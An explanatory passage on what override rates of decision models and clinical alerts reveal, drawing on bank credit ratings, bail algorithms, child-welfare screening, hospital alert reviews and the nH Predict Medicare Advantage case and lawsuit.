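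Tasche's other test uses outcomes directly. At the end of the year, the bank calculates the accuracy ratio for both the model's proposed grades and the final grades. If the final grades are worse at separating borrowers who defaulted from those who didn't, the overrides did harm. This test requires enough defaults to measure, and some portfolios have almost none. For those, Tasche suggests interviewing the experts about their reasons, which again relies on judgment, as chart review does.

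### What American regulators told banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of using models. They asked banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. If the override rate was high, or if overrides consistently improved on the model's results, that was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment."

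Overrides that consistently improve predictions are much better evidence of a model's limitations than a high override rate. If experts' final decisions predict defaults better than the model does, the experts know something that the model lacks, and its developers may be able to add it. A high rate could also come from experts who make good ratings worse, as Tasche's analysis allows. SR 11-7 did qualify its claim with "often", but it also described overrides in general as an indication that the model has limitations or is not performing as intended, without mentioning that they might indicate limitations in the experts.

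The copy of the guidance published by the FDIC (2024), another bank regulator, includes a warning that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus for each new loan, for example, has little reason to question a model that approves too many applicants. The override rate for approvals could then be low because the officer profits from the errors.

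In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The full text of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and it refers to user feedback and to "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output.

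The regulators do not explain the omission. The new guidance is shorter and leaves more to each bank's discretion, so they may have dropped the passage without rejecting its argument. SR 26-2 is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it offers no advice on what frequent overrides of a language model mean.

### When the decision hides the outcome

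Outcomes are most useful for checking overrides when researchers can observe them whatever the expert decides. If a company keeps its loan after an expert lowers its rating, the bank can see whether it defaults. But a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases have outcomes ("labels"). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects it to verification bias in medicine, where only some patients receive the test that would settle their diagnosis.

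A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it makes the loan, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. It can therefore measure the money it loses when loan officers approve applicants the model would have rejected, but not the income it loses when they reject creditworthy applicants the model would have approved.

Testing a lending model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Retraining on the same data can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which a model accepts only one type of case, all with the same outcome. Retraining on those cases pushes the model to its most extreme setting, although it has learned nothing about the cases it turned away.

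In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The shares below follow from the paper's figures.

| Algorithm's advice | What happened | Share of cases | Can researchers see the outcome? |
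|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 74% | Yes |
| Release | Detained (override) | 10% | No |
| Detain | Released (override) | 9% | Yes |
| Detain | Detained | 7% | No |

The outcome is missing for about half of the overrides, and the recorded outcomes are easy to misread. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested than those released in line with it. This gap shows that the algorithm separated higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, but not that the judges were wrong to release those it advised jailing. A fairer comparison would be with defendants who were jailed on the algorithm's advice, but nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

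Angelova and colleagues tried assuming the best and the worst about everyone in jail, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Any narrower answer needs further assumptions. One is that released and detained defendants with the same recorded characteristics were equally risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that an assumption of this type can give a precise answer, but warns that judges may have information that the records leave out. The assumption is false if judges use that information well.

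### Judges who override bail recommendations

Angelova and colleagues instead used the court's schedule. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges who worked the same kinds of shifts saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a given risk score, the misconduct rate among those released should be close to what it would be for the whole group. For each of several cutoffs, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

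This gave an estimate of how much misconduct would occur if the court released everyone below each cutoff, and therefore of how the algorithm would perform at any release rate. The researchers compared each of the 62 judges with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates the judge's tolerance for risk from the accuracy of the judge's predictions. A lenient judge may override many recommendations to detain while agreeing with the algorithm about who is riskiest.

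The judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. These are shares of judges, not of overrides, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm may still have made many good overrides. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

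The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. That figure is much less certain, with a 95% margin of error of about 28 percentage points. It depends on comparing the 15.9% misconduct rate among released defendants with the estimated rate for all defendants, including those in jail, which was surprisingly lower at 14.7%. If both rates are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a rate of only about 9%. A small error in the 14.7% estimate would change that number a lot, and the margin of error is wide enough that the jailed defendants could have been riskier than those released.

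The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm holds up better. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and tried both best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The share was 91% when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violent crime than missed court dates. It was at least 74% within every group defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge.

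It is harder to decide what counts as an override. The study classified cases by whether the defendant was released, not by what the judge ordered. If a judge set bail that the defendant seemed likely to afford but could not pay, the case counted as a detention. Judges in the weaker group were 9.9 percentage points more likely to require money bail, and they did especially badly when they required it. Some of their apparent mistakes about risk may therefore have been mistakes about defendants' finances. The same complication arises elsewhere. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, notes that some people pay cash bail and go home, while others stay in jail on another authority's order even though the judge required no cash.

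Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. A court that chose the judges with the most overrides for retraining would have picked strong and weak judges almost indiscriminately. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences in skill were real.

The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were more likely than stronger judges to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat or as having another aggravating factor, even though these flags did predict misconduct. Weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone else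 had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges showed no such change. The algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the extra detentions reflect the judges' behavior and are not evidence about the algorithm's accuracy.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. A court monitoring its override rate would have seen compliance improve, but misconduct, which the algorithm was meant to predict, barely changed.

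The bail results also illustrate why an override rate below Tasche's limit is not reassuring. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review in which six pretrial risk tools were tested on pairs of people, one who later committed misconduct and one who did not. The tools ranked between 64% and 73% of the pairs correctly. If the city's algorithm was about as good, Tasche's formula would set a limit between 33% and 40%. The formula was designed for credit ratings and may fit bail poorly, but the judges' override rate of 18% is far below that range, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm.

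We cannot tell from one city how often judges elsewhere improve on an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find high override rates in American courts but little evidence about when overrides help. They also conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Trials can measure that effect more directly by randomly choosing the cases in which judges see a score. The Dane County trial and a Utah trial described in *Triage Score* (2026) both did this. When the judge and the tool disagreed in Dane County, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Randomisation makes cases with and without a score comparable, but it does not reveal what a detained defendant would have done if released.

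### Call screeners with the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether people notice when a model's output is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send each report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers can still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

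For more than a year, some of the database searches that fed the model wrongly returned zeros. The county later recalculated the scores, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score workers saw with the correct one. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They excluded reports where workers had no choice because the law required an investigation. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

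Workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but the tool influenced which ones they chose. Among cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers still overrode 34% of the software's mandatory labels by declining to investigate. When the fault had caused the label by mistake, they overrode 43%.

Workers were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They clearly corrected for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale.

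Later decisions suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and offer the family services. Among investigated reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but only 15% of the others. This is weaker evidence than a loan default, because the decision is another employee's judgment, not a direct measure of harm to a child. The outcome is also missing for families whom the hotline screened out, because no social worker visited them.

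De-Arteaga and colleagues define a wrong score as one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data. A correctly calculated score could still be a bad prediction, and their study does not show that workers would notice. This distinction helps explain why the hotline workers did well when most of the judges did badly. The workers had heard the call and could find history in the family's records that the model had missed. The judges were trying to predict better than an algorithm that had the right data. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that new staff who have always had a score might be less likely to check the records.

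The override rate would hardly have shown the workers' skill. If they overrode 32% of correct mandatory labels and 43% of mistaken ones, the overall rate of 34% would mean that about 18% of the labels were mistaken. If the fault had become twice as common, making 36% of the labels mistaken, the override rate would have risen only to 36%. A manager could easily attribute a rise of two percentage points to a busy month.

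## Switching alerts off because they are overridden

Hospitals use override rates mostly to decide which alerts to revise or remove. The staff who run the alert system rank alerts by how often users override them and start with the most overridden. This can work even though the rate is a poor measure of accuracy, as long as someone finds out why users override an alert before switching it off.

### From report to committee

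At Brigham and Women's Hospital, information-systems staff meet monthly to review interruptive alerts that users rarely accept, usually 1% of the time or less. Khan and Schnipper explain that the staff take some of these alerts back to the committee that approved them, which usually recommended them in the first place and is often reluctant to change or retire them. Interviewees said that safety leaders worry more about a missed problem than about too many alerts. The hospital has thousands of interruptive alerts and retires no more than two a month.

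In the Mayo Clinic's review, a coordinator asked a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff why the hospital needed each of the most overridden alerts, why users overrode it and whether it needed more work. Al Wahsh and colleagues report override rates of 86% to 99% for the eight alerts whose overrides were stable. The panel traced four of the eight to regulatory requirements, so Mayo could not just drop them. Another of the eight, with a rate of 98%, prompted nurses to request an assessment for patients with suicidal thoughts. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and nurses could not act on it from within the alert. These faults are reasons to repair the alert rather than switch it off.

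### Vanderbilt's Clickbusters

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center turned this work into a competition called Clickbusters. McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (2022), describe how volunteers, most of them trained to customise the records system, chose alerts and worked through ten steps:

1. Study the alert's rules and what it asks users to do.
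2. Check how often it appears and how often users accept it.
3. Look up who built it and why.
4. Read a random sample of cases, especially ones where users did not accept the alert, along with users' comments.
5. Review the clinical evidence.
6. Decide whether to remove, correct, narrow or redesign the alert.
7. Discuss the change with clinical and technical leaders.
8. Make the change in a test version of the software.
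9. Test it and release it.
10. Monitor the results and share them.

Step 4 comes closest to a chart review, though it does not require written criteria or a second reviewer.

The organisers ranked alerts by adding the number of times each one appeared to ten times the number of pop-ups that users overrode. Flu vaccination alerts scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550, which gave them the highest burden rank. Because the score uses the number of overrides, not the rate, a good alert that appears often can outrank a faulty one that appears rarely. Volunteers earned more points for burdensome and complex alerts, and competed for trophies and gift cards, including a prize for removing the most clicks. Evaluating a change afterwards was optional, though it was worth a third of the available points.

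Over two rounds, 24 people reviewed 84 of Vanderbilt's alerts. They left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. Alerts had appeared about 488,000 times a week, and the changes cut this by about 71,000, or 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of the reduction.

McCoy and colleagues call the removed alerts "clicks busted", but only 42,982 of the original weekly alerts were interruptive. Even if all of those were removed, about 28,000 of the removed alerts never required a click. According to VUMC's *Clickbusters program takes on EHR alert fatigue* (2020), the programme's director, Adam Wright, wanted better alerts as well as fewer. The published results count only alerts, not missed errors or harm.

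Vanderbilt researchers later used machine learning to propose similar changes. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) describes software that looks for patterns in users' responses and suggests when an alert should not appear. The suggestions that experts approved would have cut the number of alerts by 9.3%. Expert review is essential to guard against suppression bias.

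### Jeddah's proposed changes

Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, reviewed the most serious category of alert at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. They counted 11,350 of these alerts in four months, identified the interaction and dose alerts that staff overrode most often, and proposed 14 refinements and four removals.

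The paper's abstract puts the expected reduction at 32% of irrelevant alerts, but its results section puts it at about 32% of all alerts. The difference could be large. If half of the alerts were irrelevant, the abstract's figure would amount to 16% of all alerts. Both figures are projections, and the paper does not report what happened to alerts, errors or patients after any change.

Some of the proposals have better support than an override rate. The most common interaction in the most severe class, which triggered 680 alerts, was between clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, and a group of stomach medicines that may weaken it. Naeem and colleagues suggest downgrading this warning because the evidence is mixed on whether the combination harms patients, and because some of the stomach medicines affect clopidogrel less than others.

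### What hospitals checked afterwards

Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two types of alert and tracked prescribing for a year. One alert only labelled a drug "powerful". The other warned doctors that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription with seven or more drugs. Together they had appeared about 13,000 times a month. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the removal did not significantly alter prescribing. But in the paper's own analysis, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by half a percentage point, which was statistically significant. Some doctors had apparently been heeding an alert that their colleagues found irritating, although the study had no comparison hospital to rule out other causes. The researchers observed no harm from the change, but they do not describe a systematic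 search for it.

The best evidence on harm comes from a warning against giving cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics, to patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. Kaiser Permanente removed the warning in Southern California in December 2017 after reviewing the medical evidence, but kept it in Northern California. Macy, McCormick and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use*, studied 4.2 million patients across the two regions. Among patients with the allergy, cephalosporins rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of antibiotic courses in Southern California, and from 15.3% to 16.2% in Northern California. The researchers found no significant change in severe allergic reactions, new infections or deaths, but could not rule out changes of around 10%.

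After the warning was removed, patients with the allergy in Southern California received cephalosporins about as often as patients without it. Many doctors had been avoiding suitable drugs because of the warning. By following it, they would have lowered its override rate and made a committee less likely to notice it.

The University of Rochester Medical Center removed the same warning in 2023, even for patients with a history of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of these higher-risk patients who received a cephalosporin rose from 27% to 67%. None of the 78 who received one after the change had an allergic reaction to it, but with so few patients, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. *Suppressing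 the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert* (Russell, Krekel and colleagues, 2023) reports that BJC HealthCare in Missouri was more cautious, suppressing the warning only for patients whose recorded reaction was not serious.

| Programme | Change | Measured afterwards | Missed errors or harm measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, Clickbusters | 10 alerts off, 42 modified | Number of alerts | No |
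| Vanderbilt, machine learning | Suggested exclusions | Nothing; number of alerts projected | No |
| Jeddah | 4 removals and 14 refinements proposed | Nothing; number of alerts projected | No |
| Gunma | 2 types of alert off | Prescribing | No systematic search described |
| Kaiser, Southern California | 1 warning off | Prescribing and patients' outcomes | Yes |
| Rochester | 1 warning off | Prescribing and patients' outcomes | Yes, but in only 235 patients |

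A hospital could measure missed errors by leaving a retired alert running silently. The Brigham already runs new alerts this way for a few weeks before launch, to see how often they would appear and how accurate they would be. A retired alert's silent log would list the patients whose doctors no longer saw the warning, and reviewers could check those patients' charts for errors.

### The case for starting with the most overridden alerts

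Removing irrelevant alerts saves time and attention. Naeem and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors received about 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them. In Gunma, 81% of doctors who answered a survey thought they saw too many alerts, and 55% admitted sometimes dismissing them unread. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and the doctors most irritated by alerts may have been the most likely to reply.

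Ranking alerts by overrides is also an efficient way to choose which to review, because a few alerts usually account for most overrides. In one month at a Dutch hospital, 24 of 86 drug-interaction alerts accounted for 72% of interaction overrides. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed these 24 to 18 physicians and six pharmacists and asked which the hospital could safely turn off. The more often users had overridden an alert, the more of the respondents wanted it turned off.

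But they did not unanimously agree to turn off any of the 24 alerts, and no alert got more than 13 of the 24 votes. Some wanted to remove an alert because they already knew about the danger, but a new colleague might not. Departments also differed in how routinely they monitored patients on these drugs. A warning that is redundant in cardiology may be needed in surgery, so it can be safer to turn an alert off for one department than for the whole hospital.

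### Valid alerts that users ignore

A committee that removes alerts just because they are often overridden will also remove valid warnings. Ward prescribers at the Brigham always overrode its kidney alerts, so these alerts would fall below the hospital's usual 1% threshold for reconsidering an alert. Yet reviewers' estimates imply that about 6,100 of the roughly 42,000 warnings were valid.

Removing an alert that everyone overrides can take away a prompt that doctors act on, because some override an alert and change the order later, as they often did at Vanderbilt. It would also end any chance of making the alert more useful. Poly and colleagues report 30.8 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts in intensive care, the highest rate among five types of alert. In Japan, Takizawa and colleagues searched a national database of medical incidents and found 13 cases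 in which staff had bypassed an existing medication alert.

A trial gives a hospital better grounds for withdrawing an alert than an override rate does. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* (2024) describes a randomised trial, in 38 clinics, of an alert designed to help primary-care doctors diagnose and treat headaches. Doctors overrode or dismissed 83% of the alerts. A chart review confirmed a headache disorder in 54% of 1,355 patients, so the alert often identified the right people. But it did not improve their headaches, which is a good reason to withdraw it in its current form.

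### Two alerts with the same override rate

Suppose a hospital shows doctors two alerts 1,000 times each in three months, and doctors override each alert 92% of the time. Alert A warns that a particular stomach medicine may weaken clopidogrel. Alert B warns that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. Reviewers check random samples of overridden and accepted cases for each alert.

| | Alert A | Alert B |
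|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 920 | 920 |
| Valid, in a sample of 100 overridden | 0 | 30 |
| Accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Valid, in a sample of 40 accepted | 0 | 36 |
| Estimated valid alerts in total | 0 | 348 |

Alert A seems only to have led doctors to change 80 prescriptions unnecessarily. Based on the sample, up to about 3% of the overridden alerts could still be valid. If the evidence that this combination harms patients is also weak, the hospital can reasonably remove the alert.

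Removing Alert B would lose about 72 useful corrections every three months, along with the chance of another 276. The reviewers therefore look for the cause of the overrides. Of the 70 false alarms in the overridden sample, 60 appeared because the software used an old test result for a patient whose kidneys had since recovered. When the alert was valid, doctors had to work out the correct dose themselves. The hospital changes the software to use the latest result and adds a button that orders the adjusted dose.

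Using the latest result would eliminate about 552 false alarms, leaving 448 alerts, of which 78% would be valid. If the button made no difference, doctors would still override 368 of the 448, or 82%. A committee that looked only at the override rate would see a modest fall from 92% and might miss that the share of valid alerts had more than doubled.

Real alerts are often harder to classify than Alert A. At the Belgian hospital, prescribers overrode 92.4% of alerts about combining a factor Xa inhibitor, a type of blood thinner, with another blood thinner. Pharmacists sent advice after 80 of the 7,216 overrides reviewed (1.1%). The alert about the enzyme CYP3A4 had the same override rate, but pharmacists sent advice after 19 of the 107 overrides reviewed (17.8%).

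The blood-thinner alert led to four times as many pieces of advice, all for patients at risk of major bleeding, even though it looks like the obvious one to remove. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* recommends giving each drug pair its own time window instead. It cites a study in which such windows, combined with information about the patient, raised acceptance of interaction alerts from 6.3% to 25.5%. Higher acceptance is encouraging, but does not by itself show that fewer patients came to harm.

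### What override reasons add

The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can suggest how to fix it. In Belgium, doctors often answered "no concurrent therapy", which pointed to the faulty time window. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) collected the reasons doctors could choose from at ten American sites. Three categories covered 78% of overrides, and each suggests a different response. If doctors mostly say they will monitor the patient, the alert could let them order the test directly. If they say the interaction is not clinically significant, the hospital should review the evidence for the warning. If they say the benefit outweighs the risk, the alert may be valid and the override reasonable.

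These reasons are weak evidence because a doctor often has to choose one to proceed, and the system usually accepts any choice. A busy doctor may click the first reason, or whichever one worked last time. Wright and colleagues found that sites offered between three and 100 reasons, and that some had nothing to do with drug interactions. In Jeddah, the same list served every type of serious alert, so a doctor could override an interaction warning with "allergy not proven". Doctors can also type a reason out of habit, as they seem to have done with "no concurrent therapy" in Belgium.

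A hospital can test whether doctors choose override reasons carelessly by shuffling the list. If whichever reason appears first becomes the most popular, many doctors are probably not reading the list. Reviewers can also check a sample of reasons against patients' charts, as they did in the Boston clinics with doctors' promises to monitor.

People who write optional comments on alerts usually have something to say, but they are rarely typical. *When Nudges Don't Budge* (2025) examines 67,412 alerts that encouraged doctors to relax blood-sugar treatment for older patients with diabetes. Doctors commented on 779 of them (1.15%), and the comments were mostly negative. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using a language model to summarise such comments, which makes it practical to review thousands of them.

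## Override rates as targets for staff

When staff often override a system, an organisation can change the system or press staff to override it less. Pressure tends to look effective because staff can agree with the model whenever they choose. The resulting drop in the override rate is not evidence about whether the model is right.

### How a monitoring figure becomes a target

Software logs each decision under a user's name, so a manager who has a department's override rate can usually get one for each employee. The manager might start by asking the people with the highest rates to explain them, then show everyone how they compare with colleagues, as Penda did in its campaign for AI Consult. Once the rate is used in appraisals, staff have a reason to agree with the model that is unrelated to the case in front of them. A measure tends to become less informative when an organisation rewards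 people for improving it, an effect known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

The earlier formula, r = qa + (1 − q)b, shows how this works. Suppose pressure makes staff drop a share *s* of their overrides of valid outputs (*a*) and invalid ones (*b*) alike. Then *a* becomes (1 − s)a, *b* becomes (1 − s)b, and:

new r = q(1 − s)a + (1 − q)(1 − s)b = (1 − s)r

The override rate falls, but *q*, the share of outputs that are valid, stays the same. In a hypothetical office that receives 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them right, a target that halves all overrides has these effects:

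| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden | 80 of 800 (a = 10%) | 40 of 800 (a = 5%) |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 120 of 200 (b = 60%) | 60 of 200 (b = 30%) |
| Override rate | 20% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong final decisions | 160 | 180 |

The wrong final decisions are the right recommendations that staff overrode plus the wrong ones they accepted. The office now makes 20 more wrong decisions than before, although its override rate has halved. A manager who put the new rate into the formula with the old values of *a* and *b* would get q = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 100%, and conclude that the model had stopped making mistakes.

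Staff may not drop overrides so evenly. If they drop the ones they are least sure about, *a* could fall proportionally more than *b*, and decisions might improve. But a target counts every override equally, so staff could just as easily drop the ones that take the most work to defend.

### The nH Predict target

One of the best-documented targets of this type comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to US public health insurance for older and disabled people. The company naviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated naviHealth in 2023 for STAT, a health news site, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints their articles.

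The company's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the tool and follows the patient's progress. The closest equivalent to an override is letting a stay continue past the projected date.

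Internal documents that STAT obtained set a goal for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. For 2023, the goal was less than 1%. A presentation to a larger group of employees also listed the 1% target and showed case managers' monthly performance against it. They met it early in the year but began to miss it in the summer.

naviHealth calculated this figure from total days, so it is not the same as an override rate of 1%. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay 101. One case manager whom STAT interviewed had 27 patients, including one with a projected stay of 17 days. If all 27 had that projection, their stays would total 459 days. The 2022 goal would allow about 14 extra days, and the 2023 goal fewer than five. One patient who needed another week could use up the entire 2023 allowance, unless others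 left early.

The 2023 document also said that the 1% included "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth had previously left short stays out, part of the apparent tightening was a change in the counting rule. Including them also means that a failed recovery could help a case manager reach the target. If a patient projected to stay 17 days went back to hospital after three, that would offset 14 days of extensions for other patients.

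Even a perfect score on this measure would not show that the algorithm was accurate, because an insurer can make a projection come true by stopping payment. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the algorithm projected that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave a nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, another naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the toilet without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. If she had gone home when the payments stopped, the recorded length of her stay would have matched the projection almost exactly.

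Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that the length of a stay depends partly on money, family support and how accessible the patient's home is. The patients in the database may have left for reasons like these, so an algorithm could accurately predict when patients leave without predicting when they are well enough to leave.

### Former employees and the company's denial

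Some former employees told STAT that nH Predict helped them understand patients' needs, and that the problem was how the company used it. After UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, they said, supervisors questioned staff who repeatedly sought longer stays and asked whether they needed retraining. Three former case managers said that staff who missed the target could be disciplined or even fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

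Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of the three to speak publicly. Lynch lost the job in 2023 after missing paperwork deadlines and several performance goals, including the one for length of stay, so the case does not show that naviHealth would dismiss someone for missing the length-of-stay target alone. In staff messages from 2021, which predate these targets, employees complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though the employees had recommended longer stays.

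UnitedHealth denied using the tool, or encouraging employees to use it, to deny care. It said physicians made those decisions under Medicare's rules, and that it judged employees on many factors. A naviHealth spokesperson did not dispute the 1% target but said it was based on company-wide data and did not apply to individual patients. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons.

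The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence for how strictly managers enforced it is weaker, since it comes mainly from a few former employees, some of whom may have had grievances. But a target can change decisions even if managers dismiss no one for missing it. A case manager who expects to explain every extension may request fewer.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgment and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's projections. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for the 1% target, so it does not independently confirm that target.

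The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", based on the share of denials that patients overturned on appeal. The few people who appeal are unrepresentative and probably have stronger cases than most, so their success rate is not the error rate for all denials, let alone for the algorithm's projections. The complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, although its source for that figure covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, which are a different type of insurance. The 90% claim still circulates. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, responded to social media posts that presented it as breaking news that September.

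In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two claims based on the insurance contracts to continue. UnitedHealth had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did. The two sides then argued over which records the company must hand over. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a Senate report that put UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care at 8.7% in 2019, when the company began using naviHealth, and 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the pandemic fell in the same years, and a denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong.

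UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) includes sworn statements from two naviHealth managers. They describe about 1,500 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, and about 122 physicians. The coordinators review continuing stays and can approve more days but cannot refuse them. If they cannot establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to a physician, who decides under Medicare's criteria. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan patients' discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing coverage.

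The coordinators' performance targets could affect denials, although UnitedHealth argued that the targets were irrelevant because coordinators do not deny care. A coordinator can approve another week without involving a physician, but one who is worried about a target may instead refer the same patient to a physician, who can refuse. Denials could then rise even if no physician had a target or looked at the algorithm's projection.

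In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on the coordinators' evaluation, pay and discipline since November 2017. These documents could show how managers enforced the target. The order does not require the company to disclose nH Predict's data, rules or source code, so the case may reveal much more about pressure on staff than about the algorithm's accuracy. The order also does not decide whether the company used the tool to make coverage decisions.

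The most recent filings have not settled that question either. UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over rates that companies have filed with a regulator. The court agreed, and the company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from 4 September, denies the allegations about the 1% target and discipline, which is a broader denial than the spokesperson gave STAT in 2023.

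In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Elkins later extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Nurses who disagree with an alert

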